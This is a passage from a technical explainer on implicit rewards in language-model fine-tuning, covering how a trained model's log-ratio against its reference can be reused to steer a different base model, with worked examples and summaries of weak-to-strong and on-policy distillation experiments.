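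The two implicit rewards could agree even if the developer had misidentified the references. Suppose an earlier round of training had added the same preference g to both references, and the developer used the models from before that round as the references, with the same β throughout. Both implicit rewards would then equal r + g, up to a constant for each prompt, so they would agree perfectly. They would also agree if both runs used a reward model with the same flaw.

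Disagreement would show that at least one assumption was false, but not which one. Suppose the policy trained from the second reference gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, instead of the optimal 0.333, 0.250 and 0.417. Its log-ratios would be +0.560, 0 and −0.357. B would score 0.357 higher than C, whereas they score the same with the original reference, and no choice of β could reconcile the two results.

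The two runs may disagree because they used different rewards. The second reference writes C half the time, so labellers would have seen far more of it, and a reward model fitted to their choices might have learned to penalise it. Alternatively, the second run may have stopped early, or its network may have been unable to represent the best policy. The error could also be in the first run, which would rarely have sampled C and might have set C's probability mostly by generalising from other text. A wrong reference or a training method without a true KL penalty could produce the same disagreement.

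A developer could narrow down the cause of a disagreement by repeating the test with a reward that is known exactly, such as the score from an automatic check. Any disagreement would then come from the training or the references, and comparing each implicit reward with the known score would show which run had gone wrong.

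## Applying the reward to a different base model: the theory

If implicit rewards from different references agree, a developer could measure a reward from an old base model and the policy trained from it, then use that reward to steer a new base model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a way to imitate the fine-tuning of a large model using a pair of small models. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, do it to save computation. Reinforcement learning requires the model in training to write many responses, which takes more computation for a large model, so they run it on a small model and reuse that model's log-ratio.

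### Keeping the reward and replacing the reference

Let π_ref be the old base, π the policy trained from it, and π_ref′ the new base. The best policy for the same reward with the new base and a penalty of weight β′ is

π′(y|x) ∝ π_ref′(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β′),

where ∝ means that the right side must be rescaled to sum to one. Substituting the implicit reward for r gives

π′(y|x) ∝ π_ref′(y|x) [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^(β/β′).

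If β′ = β, this multiplies the new base's probabilities by the old ratio. If the new base is also the same as the old one, the formula returns π. The level of the implicit reward depends on the old base, but this doesn't affect the result because the prompt constant cancels in the rescaling.

In the three-response example, suppose a new base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The rewards are still 0.693, 0 and 0, and β = β′ = 1.

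| Response | New base | New base × exp(reward) | New policy | Old trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (helpful) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.462 | 0.75 |
| B (evasive) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.231 | 0.249 |
| C (harmful) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.308 | 0.0006 |

The new policy is optimal for the same reward as the old one, but it produces the harmful response 31% of the time.

### Same reward, same behaviour or same improvement

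Whether this transfer succeeds depends on its aim. The developer may want to keep the same reward differences, reproduce the old policy's behaviour, or give the new base model the same improvement the old one received.

The formula guarantees only the same reward differences. For any two responses,

log [π′(y₁)/π′(y₂)] = log [π_ref′(y₁)/π_ref′(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β′.

Training therefore shifts the log-odds between two responses by the same amount whichever model it starts from. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls this relative matching and contrasts it with absolute matching, in which the new model copies the old policy's probabilities.

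Copying the old policy requires a different reward, β log(π/π_ref′), with the new base in the denominator. In the example, A's reward would have to exceed C's by 7.38 instead of 0.693. When this reward and the KL penalty have equal weight, the new base cancels from the objective, leaving only the divergence from the old policy. This is the objective of on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities on them.

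Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that the cancellation fails if the reward and the penalty have different weights. Suppose the log-ratio counts 1.25 times as much as the penalty. The best policy then produces C about once in 1,800 responses if the old base is the reference in both terms, and about once in 9,500 if the new base is. Yang and colleagues recommend using the teacher's own base when it is available, because a ratio against an unrelated base also reflects differences in what the two base models know and can do.

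The same reward differences also do not guarantee the same improvement. A's odds against the other two responses double whatever the base, but the rise in A's probability depends on its starting value. The rises of 15 percentage points from the old base and 16 from the new one are similar only by coincidence. If the base gave A a probability of 0.01, the rise would be only one point, and from 0.99 it would be half a point.

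The gain in expected reward depends on how much the reward varies among the base's own responses. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) gives a lower bound on this gain,

V(1 − exp(−R/β′))/R,

where V is the variance of the reward under the base and R is the range of the reward. For the new base in the example, the bound is 0.073 and the actual gain is 0.112.

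### The harmful response

Training on the new base reduced C from 40% to 31%, but it reduced B by the same factor because the two have the same reward. The old policy rarely produced C because the old base already rarely did, and the log-ratio leaves out whatever the two models have in common. This supports the second reading, on which the reward records a change to one particular reference.

A defender of the first reading can reply that the labellers had too few chances to reject C. If both responses in each pair came from the old base, C would appear in only about one comparison in 500, so its reward of 0 might be extrapolated from other responses rather than based on the labellers' preferences.

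Suppose that people would in fact choose B over C 99 times in 100. C's true reward is then −4.60, and training the new base on it would reduce C to 0.4% of responses, compared with 31% under the mistaken reward. With the old base, the mistake would be almost invisible, because C would appear at most about six times in 10,000 responses under either reward. C would lower the expected true reward by only 0.003 with the old base, compared with 1.41 with the new base trained on the mistaken reward.

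This reply is sound if the labellers had the missing preference. Comparisons that included C would then have put the avoidance into the reward, and it would have transferred. But if the labellers were indifferent between evasion and harm, more comparisons would not help. A developer also has to know which responses to include. Pairs drawn from the new base would include C 64% of the time, but collecting them means paying for new labels, which is part of the cost that transfer was supposed to avoid.

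Another remedy is to keep the old base as a second reference. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the best policy when the penalty is a weighted average of divergences from several references. A weighted geometric mean of the references replaces the single reference in the usual formula. It is the product of their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, rescaled to sum to 1. With equal weights on the old and new bases, C falls to 1.6% of responses even though its reward is still 0. The result assumes one reward shared by all the references, as the first reading does, but C becomes rarer because of the old base. The old base would also suppress any good responses that only the new base can produce.

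### The missing scale

The old pair of models determines only r/β, so the reward gap could be 0.693 with β = 1 or 0.069 with β = 0.1. To use the reward with β′ = 0.5, a developer would have to square the ratio in the first case and raise it to the power 0.2 in the second. Starting from the new base, A's probability would be 63% in the first case and 33% in the second.

Setting β′ = β avoids the question, because the power is then 1 whatever β was. But it also carries over the old developer's choice of how close a model should stay to its base, which may not suit the new developer.

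Some training methods discard the scale of the reward even earlier. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), whose *PoEM* combines the log-ratios of several trained models to predict the result of training on a new reward, note that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to each prompt, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. DPO also discards the scale when an automatic score ranks the pairs, because it uses only which response scored higher.

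GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can also make the reward depend on the old model. For a pass-or-fail reward, the gap between passing and failing becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's pass rate on the prompt. The gap is 2 when the model passes half the time and about 10 when it passes 99% of the time. Since the distortion differs between prompts, no single β′ can undo it.

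Feng and colleagues deal with the unknown scale by adjusting the penalty during training. They raise it slightly when the average log-ratio of the new model's likely tokens is positive, and lower it slightly when the average is negative. This may keep training stable, but it does not recover the scale, because the adjustment depends on the level of the log-ratio, which depends on the old base. If the rule were applied to whole responses in the example, without their limits on the penalty, it would settle at the penalty that gives A a probability of 68%, where the positive and negative log-ratios cancel. If the old base had been the second reference from the first reading, with the same rewards, the average would be positive at any penalty. The rule would then keep raising the penalty, and A's probability would fall back towards the new base's 30%.

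### Responses that both old models rarely produce

A ratio of two very small probabilities can be badly wrong without affecting either model's behaviour much. Suppose training left C's probability at 0.00125 instead of the optimal 0.000625. The old policy's objective would fall by only 0.0002, so training would do little to correct the error. But C's log-ratio would change from −0.470 to +0.223, the same as A's. Multiplying the new base's probabilities by these ratios would make C the most common response, at 47%.

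Hamidieh and colleagues give a formula that explains why the damage grows. If δ is the error in the reward, the divergence between the policy it produces and the correct one is approximately

Var(δ) / (2β′²),

where the variance runs over responses from the policy that the mistaken reward produces. An error on C barely contributes when that policy almost never writes C, but it contributes a great deal when C makes up half the output. In the example, the exact divergence is about 240 times as large with the new base as with the old one.

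They also prove that if the reward is within ε of the true one for every response, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt, the resulting policy's objective is within 2ε of the best possible. The proof holds whichever reference the policy starts from, so an accurate reward does transfer in this sense. But a log-ratio may be accurate only for responses that the old models produced reasonably often.

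Training can make the problem worse. Feng and colleagues warn that if the penalty is too weak, the new model may drift towards text that has low probability under both old models. A large positive ratio there could be an error, and rewarding it would make the new model produce more of that text. If the penalty is too strong, the new model cannot follow the ratio even where it is reliable.

Mitchell and colleagues' formula can also be read as the old trained policy multiplied by π_ref′/π_ref, which becomes very large when the old base gives a token almost no probability. To prevent this, they tried replacing the factor with 1 for tokens outside the trained policy's most likely set. If we treat each response in the example as one token, C keeps its weight of 0.000625 from the old policy and ends up at about one response in 900. For unlikely tokens, the result therefore stays close to the old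 policy's behaviour instead of preserving the same reward.

### Multiplying the ratios token by token

The formula for π′ applies to whole responses, and sampling from it exactly would require a sum over every possible text. Mitchell and colleagues instead apply the old ratio at each step:

π̃(a|s) ∝ π_ref′(a|s) π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s).

They rescale the probabilities at every token, which they acknowledge is an approximation. It is exact when the old and new base models are the same, but it can miss the best policy when the models differ.

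An example with responses of at most two tokens shows why. The first token is a or b. The response ends after b, while a is followed by a second token, g or h. The old base gives each option a probability of 0.5 at both steps. The reward is ln 4 for ag and 0 for ah and b, and β = β′ = 1. The new base differs only in giving g a probability of 0.1 after a.

| Response | New base | Best policy | Per-token product |
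|---|---|---|---|
| ag | 0.05 | 0.174 | 0.220 |
| ah | 0.45 | 0.391 | 0.495 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.435 | 0.286 |

The two policies match after a. Both choose g 31% of the time, because the response ends with that token and no later choices affect its value. The per-token product is wrong at the first token, where it chooses a 71% of the time and the best policy chooses it 57%.

Token a earns no reward by itself. Its log-ratio depends on the soft value of what may follow, calculated with the old base's probabilities. By the identity of Rafailov and colleagues, training the old base multiplied the odds of a against b by the exponential of that soft value:

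0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

With the new base, a leads to the rewarded ending less often, so the factor should be

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3.

The per-token product still uses a factor of 2.5. If the new base instead chose *g* 90% of the time, the correct factor would be 3.7, and the product would choose *a* too rarely.

In a longer response, the same error can arise at every token before the last. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* finds that the ideal correction to a token's logit is the log of a normalising sum over its continuations. That sum has to use the model being steered.

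A test that measured only reward would not reveal the mistake in this example, because the per-token product has a higher expected reward than the best policy (0.305 compared with 0.241). But the product is also further from the new base, so its objective after the KL penalty is lower (0.093 compared with 0.140).

Hamidieh and colleagues give the exact relation between the two distributions. A response's probability under the whole-response distribution is its per-token probability multiplied by the normalising sums from all its steps, then rescaled over whole responses. In the example, the sum after a is 1.3/2.5, or 0.52, and multiplying by it removes the excess weight on a.

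They used this relation to measure the gap when combining several policies trained from the same base. For responses of 96 tokens, the KL divergence of the per-token distribution from the exact one ranged from 0.6 to 2.7. Correcting the per-token distribution changed the average reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, the corrected distribution was further than the uncorrected one from the policy that reinforcement learning produced. The approximation may therefore matter less in practice than the theory suggests, but these tests did not change the base, so they did not measure the error in the two-token example.

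A developer can avoid this error by training the new base model instead of multiplying probabilities during generation. If the credit for each token includes the log-ratios of all later tokens, the old soft values cancel over the response, leaving the original reward and a constant that depends only on the prompt. Feng and colleagues begin with such an objective, but in practice they credit each token only with its own log-ratio. If the penalty also applies one token at a time, the best policy for this simpler objective is again the per-token product.

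Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each token has its own reward and optimising one step at a time. In the two-token example, that would mean treating ln 2.5 as a reward for choosing a over b, although that value depends entirely on what the old base model was likely to write next.

According to Yang and colleagues, current work on on-policy distillation also ignores later tokens. This is harmless for copying the old policy, because a model that matches the old policy's next-token probabilities after every possible prefix also matches its probabilities for whole responses. But later tokens do matter when the aim is to keep the old reward and change the base model.

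## Applying the reward to a different base model: the experiments

Researchers have applied an old log-ratio to a new base model in two ways. Some add it to the new model's log-probabilities as it generates text, and others use it as a training signal for the new model.

### Adjusting a large model as it writes

Mitchell and colleagues took the first approach, combining a small pair's log-ratio with a large base model, and called it emulated fine-tuning. One example asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gave high probability to his birth year as well as to two cities. Its fine-tuned version had learned to answer with a place but could not identify the correct city. The large base model favored the correct city but did not reliably answer the question. Adding the log-ratio made the year unlikely and kept the correct city more likely than the other.

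The main experiments used Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon models. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the largest base models had 65, 70 and 180 billion respectively. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of responses to 512 prompts and counted their factual errors. The results were put on a scale where the small fine-tuned model scored 0 and the large fine-tuned model scored 1. Combining a large base model with the log-ratio from a pair of small models scored nearly 0.7 for factuality and less for helpfulness. Combining a small base model with the log-ratio from a pair of large models mostly improved helpfulness. Factual knowledge therefore came mainly from the base model, and helpfulness mainly from the fine-tuning. This fits the second reading, in which the log-ratio is a change in behaviour and the base model supplies everything else.

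The factuality scores are noisy. On 100 test answers, GPT-4 and crowd workers agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Ratios for rare tokens added few errors in these experiments. With Llama-2, the filter that ignores the change of base for unlikely tokens reduced errors per prompt from 0.300 to 0.289 at its mildest setting, but two stricter settings raised them to about 0.35. The ratios may have had little effect because the old and new bases belonged to the same family, so they rarely gave a token very different probabilities.

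### Amplifying the change

A developer can also train the new model, which avoids running three models for every response. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, trained a strong model so that its own log-ratio would match a weak pair's on a fixed set of responses. With β′ for the new penalty and π_ref′ for the new base, as before, the target is

(β′/β) log [π′(y|x)/π_ref′(y|x)] = log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

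The weak pair was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct before and after DPO, and the strong model was Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The benchmark was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests on which a judge model compares each response with one from an early version of GPT-4. The weak pair's log-ratio raised the strong model's win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, whereas training the strong model directly with DPO on the same preference data left it at 39.3%. DPO had raised the weak model's win rate only from 2.4% to 4.0%. In a similar test with Llama models, DPO lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 12.6% to 11.2%, yet the log-ratio from that pair raised the 8-billion-parameter model's from 48.3% to 57.2%. A weak model's score is evidently a poor guide to how useful its log-ratio will be.

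Part of the gain comes from amplification, not transfer. In the Qwen experiments, Zhu and colleagues set β′/β to 0.1, which raises the old probability ratio to the tenth power. As a control, they applied a 7B model's log-ratio to that model's own starting point. With β′ = β, the win rate was 10.9%, close to the DPO model's 11.2%, as the formula predicts when the old and new bases are the same. With β′/β = 0.1, it rose to 15.3% without any transfer. But the 1.5B pair's log-ratio produced 27.7% with the same setting and judge, so amplification does not explain the whole gain.

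The target also omits the prompt constant. Suppose the new base from the previous section, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, is trained on data containing only A and B. If β′ = β and the trained model matches the original log-ratios of +0.223 and −0.470 exactly, A gets 0.375 and B gets 0.1875, which leaves 0.4375 for C. This makes C, the harmful response, more likely, whereas the best policy for the same reward would reduce its probability to 0.308. This happens because the level of the old log-ratio depends on the old base. Matching the difference between two responses' log-ratios would avoid the error.

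### Choosing the denominator

These methods all divide by the model the old training started from. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Dr. SoW* whether that is the best choice. They built log-ratios from 221 pairs of models, 100 based on Llama and 121 on Mistral, and used each one to score the responses in RewardBench. Each RewardBench item pairs a response that people verified as better with one they verified as worse, so guessing scores 50%. Accuracy rose with the gap between the two models' Arena-Hard scores and was around 50% when the gap was near zero.

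Some of the models had gone through several rounds of DPO, with each round using the previous round's model as its reference. The theory of implicit rewards appears to favour that reference as the denominator, but the original base model gave more accurate scores. This is less of a conflict than it seems, because log-ratios add across rounds:

log (π₂/π₀) = log (π₂/π₁) + log (π₁/π₀).

Dividing by the base model gives the total change over all rounds, while dividing by the previous round's model gives only the change from the latest round. RewardBench measures agreement with people's judgements, not how well the reward used in the latest round is recovered.

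Including an earlier training stage in the ratio can also make the scores less accurate. For one DPO model based on Mistral-7B, dividing by its true reference, an instruction-tuned model, gave an accuracy of 77.2% overall and 82.4% on safety items. Dividing by the original base gave 71.9% and 62.8%. The log-ratio between the instruction-tuned model and the base was only 52.8% accurate on safety items, so including that stage probably added mostly noise.

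Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, found an even larger effect within a single training run. They used a 4B model's log-ratio to guide the training of an 8B model on a reasoning task called Color Cube. The 8B model stalled at 52.5% correct when the reference was the 4B model's starting point, but reached 89.5% when the reference was a checkpoint from 30 steps into its training. The 4B model's responses had become much shorter during those first 30 steps, so the full log-ratio strongly favoured short responses. Using the later reference removed most of that preference, but also some of the early improvement on the task.

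The most useful denominator therefore varies. It was a model earlier than the true reference for the models trained with several rounds of DPO, a later model for Color Cube, and the true reference in the Sokoban experiment of Oh and colleagues. This fits poorly with the first reading, in which dividing by the reference only removes something that training put in. A log-ratio includes every change between two models, so the choice of denominator determines which changes it includes.

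### Learning from a weaker model without copying it

The most thorough test of transfer through training is direct on-policy distillation, or Direct-OPD, from Feng and colleagues. The main teacher pair consists of R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, the model that other researchers produced from it by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The new model, or student, is trained to

maximise over π′: E[log (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] − (β′/β) KL(π′ ‖ π_ref′),

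where π and π_ref are the two teachers and π_ref′ is the student's starting point. The whole-response optimum is the transfer formula from the previous section. Nothing checks the student's answers during this training.

The student writes four responses to each mathematics problem, each up to 2,048 tokens long. At every position, the method computes the log-ratio of the two teachers' probabilities for each of the student's 16 most likely next tokens. The update makes tokens with positive log-ratios more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely, with larger weights on tokens to which the student already assigns higher probability.

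Feng and colleagues compared Direct-OPD with ordinary on-policy distillation, in which the student imitates the trained teacher. They used R1-Distill-7B as the student and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The student initially scored 56.7%, already above JustRL-1.5B's 51.3%. Imitation lowered the student's score to about 50%, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%.

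The same teacher can lower or raise a student's probability of taking a correct step, depending on whether the student imitates the teacher or uses its log-ratio. Suppose a proof has two possible next steps, and reinforcement learning raised the small teacher model's probability of the correct one from 0.2 to 0.4. The student already takes that step with probability 0.6. Imitation would lower this to 0.4. The log-ratio instead measures the change from training, which multiplied the odds of the correct step by 2.67. Applying the same factor to the student with β′ = β raises its probability to 0.8. The small model still gives the wrong step a probability of 0.6, which affects what the student would imitate but mostly cancels from the log-ratio.

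The gains extended to other students and to a second teacher pair, in which QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B is the trained model. All the figures are percentages.

| Trained teacher | Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| JustRL-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
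| JustRL-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 56.3 | 61.2 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, although the researchers sampled 32 answers to each. The two starting scores for R1-Distill-7B differ by up to one point, a rough measure of the sampling noise. Every gain in the table is larger than that.

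Feng and colleagues compared the most likely tokens of student and teacher during training. The overlap rose for R1-Distill-7B, which shares the JustRL teacher's style of reasoning. It stayed lower for the Qwen3 students, but they improved anyway, so the students were not simply converging on the teacher.

Transfer also saved computation. In a separate comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 graphics processors took about 160 hours for R1-Distill-1.5B and about 320 hours for R1-Distill-7B. Transferring the small model's log-ratio to the 7B model took another 4 hours on 8 processors. Once the small model had trained for 600 steps or more, transfer gave better AIME 2025 scores than training the 7B model directly for a similar time. At 300 steps, the small model had changed less and its log-ratio was less useful. With Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, transfer and direct training both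 scored 63.5%.

### When a higher reward goes with lower accuracy

Feng and colleagues found that students with a higher average log-ratio did not consistently solve more problems. If the log-ratio were an accurate reward for the student, they should have, at least at a similar distance from their starting point. When the KL penalty was varied, the highest log-ratio went with the best accuracy for some teacher-student pairs and with worse accuracy for others. The best fixed value of β′/β also depended on the pair, and their settings ranged from 0.8 to 2.

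They attribute this to students drifting into text to which both teachers assign low probability. Long responses seem to make the problem worse. After 40 training steps, a Qwen3-1.7B student trained on responses of about 6,000 tokens had moved further in the teacher's direction than one trained on about 2,000, but it scored lower on the AIME problems (45.6% compared with 48.8%). A plausible explanation is that late in a long response, the student's text no longer resembles anything the small teachers would generate. Training on the shorter responses was enough to change the student's token preferences throughout responses of about 16,000 tokens.

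A developer therefore can't tell from the log-ratio alone whether transfer is working, and needs some problems with known answers to choose the settings. Feng and colleagues compared settings on AIME 2024 and 2025, which also appear in the table above, so the gains shown for those exams may be slightly too high.

### Changes that reverse during training

A log-ratio between the first and last models of a training run also doesn't show what happened in between. Training may have made a token more likely at first and then less likely. In *Waypoint-OPD*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a checkpoint from the middle of the run to find such reversals. At each position in the student's response, they computed an early change (from the start to the middle) and a late change (from the middle to the end) for the student's 16 most likely tokens. They subtracted the average over the 16 tokens from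 each change to remove any shift the tokens shared. They then multiplied the total change by the cosine similarity between the early and late changes, or by zero if that was negative.

The teacher was Qwen3-4B, whose average score on seven mathematics competitions rose from 24.8% to 56.1% during reinforcement learning. The table gives the students' averages on the same tests.

| Student | Before | Imitation | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
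|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |

The filter improved on Direct-OPD by 1.6 to 2.2 points in mathematics and by 1.2 to 2.7 points on programming tests with a separate teacher. In mathematics, the 8B student's average fell to 53.5% without the filter and to 51.2% when Hou and colleagues shuffled the filter's weights among positions. The benefit therefore depended on which positions the filter weakened. Moving the middle checkpoint 100 steps earlier or later made almost no difference.

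However, the comparison may overstate the filter's benefit. During training, the student models generated responses of up to 16,384 tokens, eight times the limit that Feng and colleagues chose after finding that longer responses could lower accuracy. Some of the benefit may have come from removing unreliable signal late in long responses, which a shorter limit might also have done.

A reversal on a single token is not necessarily a sign of error, because soft values depend on β and single tokens can reverse even under perfect training. For whole responses, treating a reversal as a sign of error would be reasonable if each checkpoint were the best policy for the same reward at a progressively smaller β. Both changes would then be positive multiples of the reward, up to a prompt constant, and could never conflict.

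Suppose a response starts with a or b, each with probability 0.5 under the reference. Token b ends the response with a reward of 0.5. After a, the reference reaches an ending with reward 1 only 10% of the time and otherwise gets 0. With β = 1, the best policy still usually misses the good ending after a, so training lowers the log-odds of a against b by 0.34. With β = 0.1, the policy almost always reaches that ending, so a becomes the better choice. Its log-odds are then 3.04 higher than at β = 1, and 2.70 higher than under the reference. The filter would discard this correct preference because the early and late changes have opposite signs. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the changes does not guarantee a useful signal, and their results suggest only that filtering did more good than harm on these tasks.

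### Conflicting results for the same method

Other experiments were much less favourable to Direct-OPD. Park and colleagues compared several methods for using a 4B teacher to train an 8B student on AIME 2024 and two reasoning tasks. Direct-OPD's log-ratio reward raised the average score from 13.2% to 37.8%, but imitation reached 45.7% and ordinary reinforcement learning reached 45.4%.

The scoring explains part of the difference, because Park and colleagues averaged five checkpoints over 150 training steps, which favours methods that improve quickly. They also used the settings published for Direct-OPD, although the best penalty depends on the pair of models. Their students started well below the trained teacher, so they had much to gain from imitation, whereas R1-Distill-7B had started above its teacher. But the starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the students of Hou and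 colleagues also started far below their teacher and still did better with Direct-OPD than with imitation.

Park and colleagues give the log-ratio a smaller role in their own method, reverse distillation. The student learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its answers are checked automatically. At each token, the method makes the part of the update that lies along the teacher's log-ratio up to 1.5 times as large, whether the update follows the teacher's direction or opposes it. If the automatic check produces no update, the log-ratio has no effect. The method needs no estimate of β because it uses only the direction of the log-ratio, not its size.

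Reverse distillation averaged 60.8% in the same comparison. On Knights & Knaves logic puzzles, a teacher that solved only 29% of the problems helped its student reach about 88%. As training went on, the angle between the student's updates and the teacher's direction moved towards 90 degrees, so the log-ratio was less and less related to what the student was still learning. These results support using a log-ratio to guide early training more than using it as a complete statement of the goal.

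### The limits of the evidence

Most recent successes come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. These tasks avoid the hardest case for transfer. A model learning mathematics makes many mistakes that training can discourage, whereas the old model in the three-response example almost never wrote the harmful response.

The models are also closely related. Hou and colleagues used only Qwen3 models with compatible tokenizers, and Zhu and colleagues did not test transfer between different architectures. Even R1-Distill and Qwen3 are related, since DeepSeek made the 1.5B and 7B R1-Distill models by fine-tuning earlier Qwen models. Direct-OPD needs a shared vocabulary because it compares probabilities for the same token under three models.

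Scoring whole responses removes that requirement, and Xu and colleagues used this to transfer a reward between model families. They ranked responses with the log-ratio of a Mistral pair and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rankings. Its Arena-Hard win rate rose from 22.3% to 34.6%, compared with 30.6% when a leading explicit reward model supplied the rankings. On another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the explicit reward model's rankings gave the better result, 55.2% against 39.9%. So a log-ratio can be useful to an unrelated model, at least for ranking its responses. The choice of pair still mattered, because training on rankings from the log-ratio between the instruction-tuned Mistral model and its base barely changed Llama's scores.

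The successes are also weaker evidence about rewards than they may appear. Feng and colleagues used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning they ran themselves, and Hou and colleagues used none when they trained their teachers. Without a penalty, fully successful training would eliminate incorrect answers, so the finite log-ratios in these experiments depend on how far training had gone when it stopped. The log-ratios were useful to other models as records of a change, which fits the second reading and doesn't require the log-ratio to be the reward from training.

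A few of the experiments concern values and safety more directly. Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to train one Llama-2-7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless. They mixed the two log-ratios in different proportions and applied the mixture to either the 7B base or the 70B base. By GPT-4's judgments, the larger base gave more helpful responses at a given rate of harmful ones. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness also changed smoothly with the proportions, so a developer could adjust it without further training.

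Zhu and colleagues took a log-ratio learned from comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue and applied it to a 7B model. The judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred that model's responses to the dataset's preferred responses 61.8% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a model trained directly with DPO. But the judge had to weigh harm and appropriateness together and then name the more helpful response, so the result doesn't show whether harmful responses became rarer. Xu and colleagues raised their log-ratio's accuracy on safety items from 82.4% to 91.0% by adding safety guidelines to the prompt. They trained Llama on the resulting rankings but reported only its scores on general chat benchmarks. None of these three studies isolated the case in which the new base model often writes harmful text that the old one almost never wrote.

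## Whether a separately trained reward model escapes its base model

An explicit reward model has no reference policy in its formula, and its training uses only people's choices between responses. So if the first reading is right, developers who start from different base models but use the same comparisons will end up with the same reward differences. One reason to doubt this is that developers almost always make a reward model out of an existing language model, and their comparisons cover a tiny share of the texts it must score.

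### Dependence by definition and dependence by learning

An implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), depends on a base model by definition because it includes π_ref. Changing π_ref changes the scores, however much training data was used. An explicit reward can depend on a base model only through its training, which starts from the base model's weights. A finite set of comparisons may not override everything those weights contain. An implicit reward also has this second dependence, since its policy π starts from the base model too.

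A reward defined relative to a reference policy still depends on that policy however many comparisons are added, but anyone who has the policy can calculate exactly what it contributes. A separately trained reward model depends on its base model through learning, and this dependence should shrink as comparisons accumulate, provided the network can fit them. But no formula gives the base model's share of the reward model's score, so nobody can subtract it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model's scores away from the labelled data as learned rather than observed.

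The three-response example shows how this happens. An explicit reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose the representations of A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), people compare only these two, and training adjusts only the weights, starting from zero. Once training has made A's score 0.693 higher than B's, A scores +0.347 and B scores −0.347. The score of the harmful response C then depends on how the base model represents it. If C's representation is (0.2, 0.8), its score is −0.208. If another base model represents C as (0.8, 0.2), the same comparisons give it a score of +0.208, much closer to the score of the helpful response than to that of the evasive one.

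C's representation is a weighted average of the other two, so comparisons that included C would help here only if training also changed the representations, which it usually does.

### Following the words or following the meaning

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that implicit and explicit rewards trained on the same comparisons ranked new responses about equally well on held-out data from the training set, but not on other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of tests on the held-out data and in over 90% of tests on other datasets, where the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. If the two rewards were equivalent, they should have performed about equally well on both kinds of data. The explicit reward also produced a better policy when Lin and colleagues used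 each reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 reached 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause by working out how one training step on one comparison changes the score of some other response. They assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed. If people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the explicit reward of a new response ȳ to a prompt x̄ changes by approximately

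Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η g ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩,

where h is the hidden representation, η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote the inner product, a measure of similarity. A new response therefore gains if the base model represents it more like the preferred response than like the rejected one, whatever words it contains.

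For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a response in the comparison. Each term is the similarity of the two tokens' contexts multiplied by a coefficient ρ. For a token a in the new response and a token b in the preferred one,

ρ = 1[a = b] − π(a | b's context) − π(b | a's context) + Σ_v π(v | a's context) π(v | b's context),

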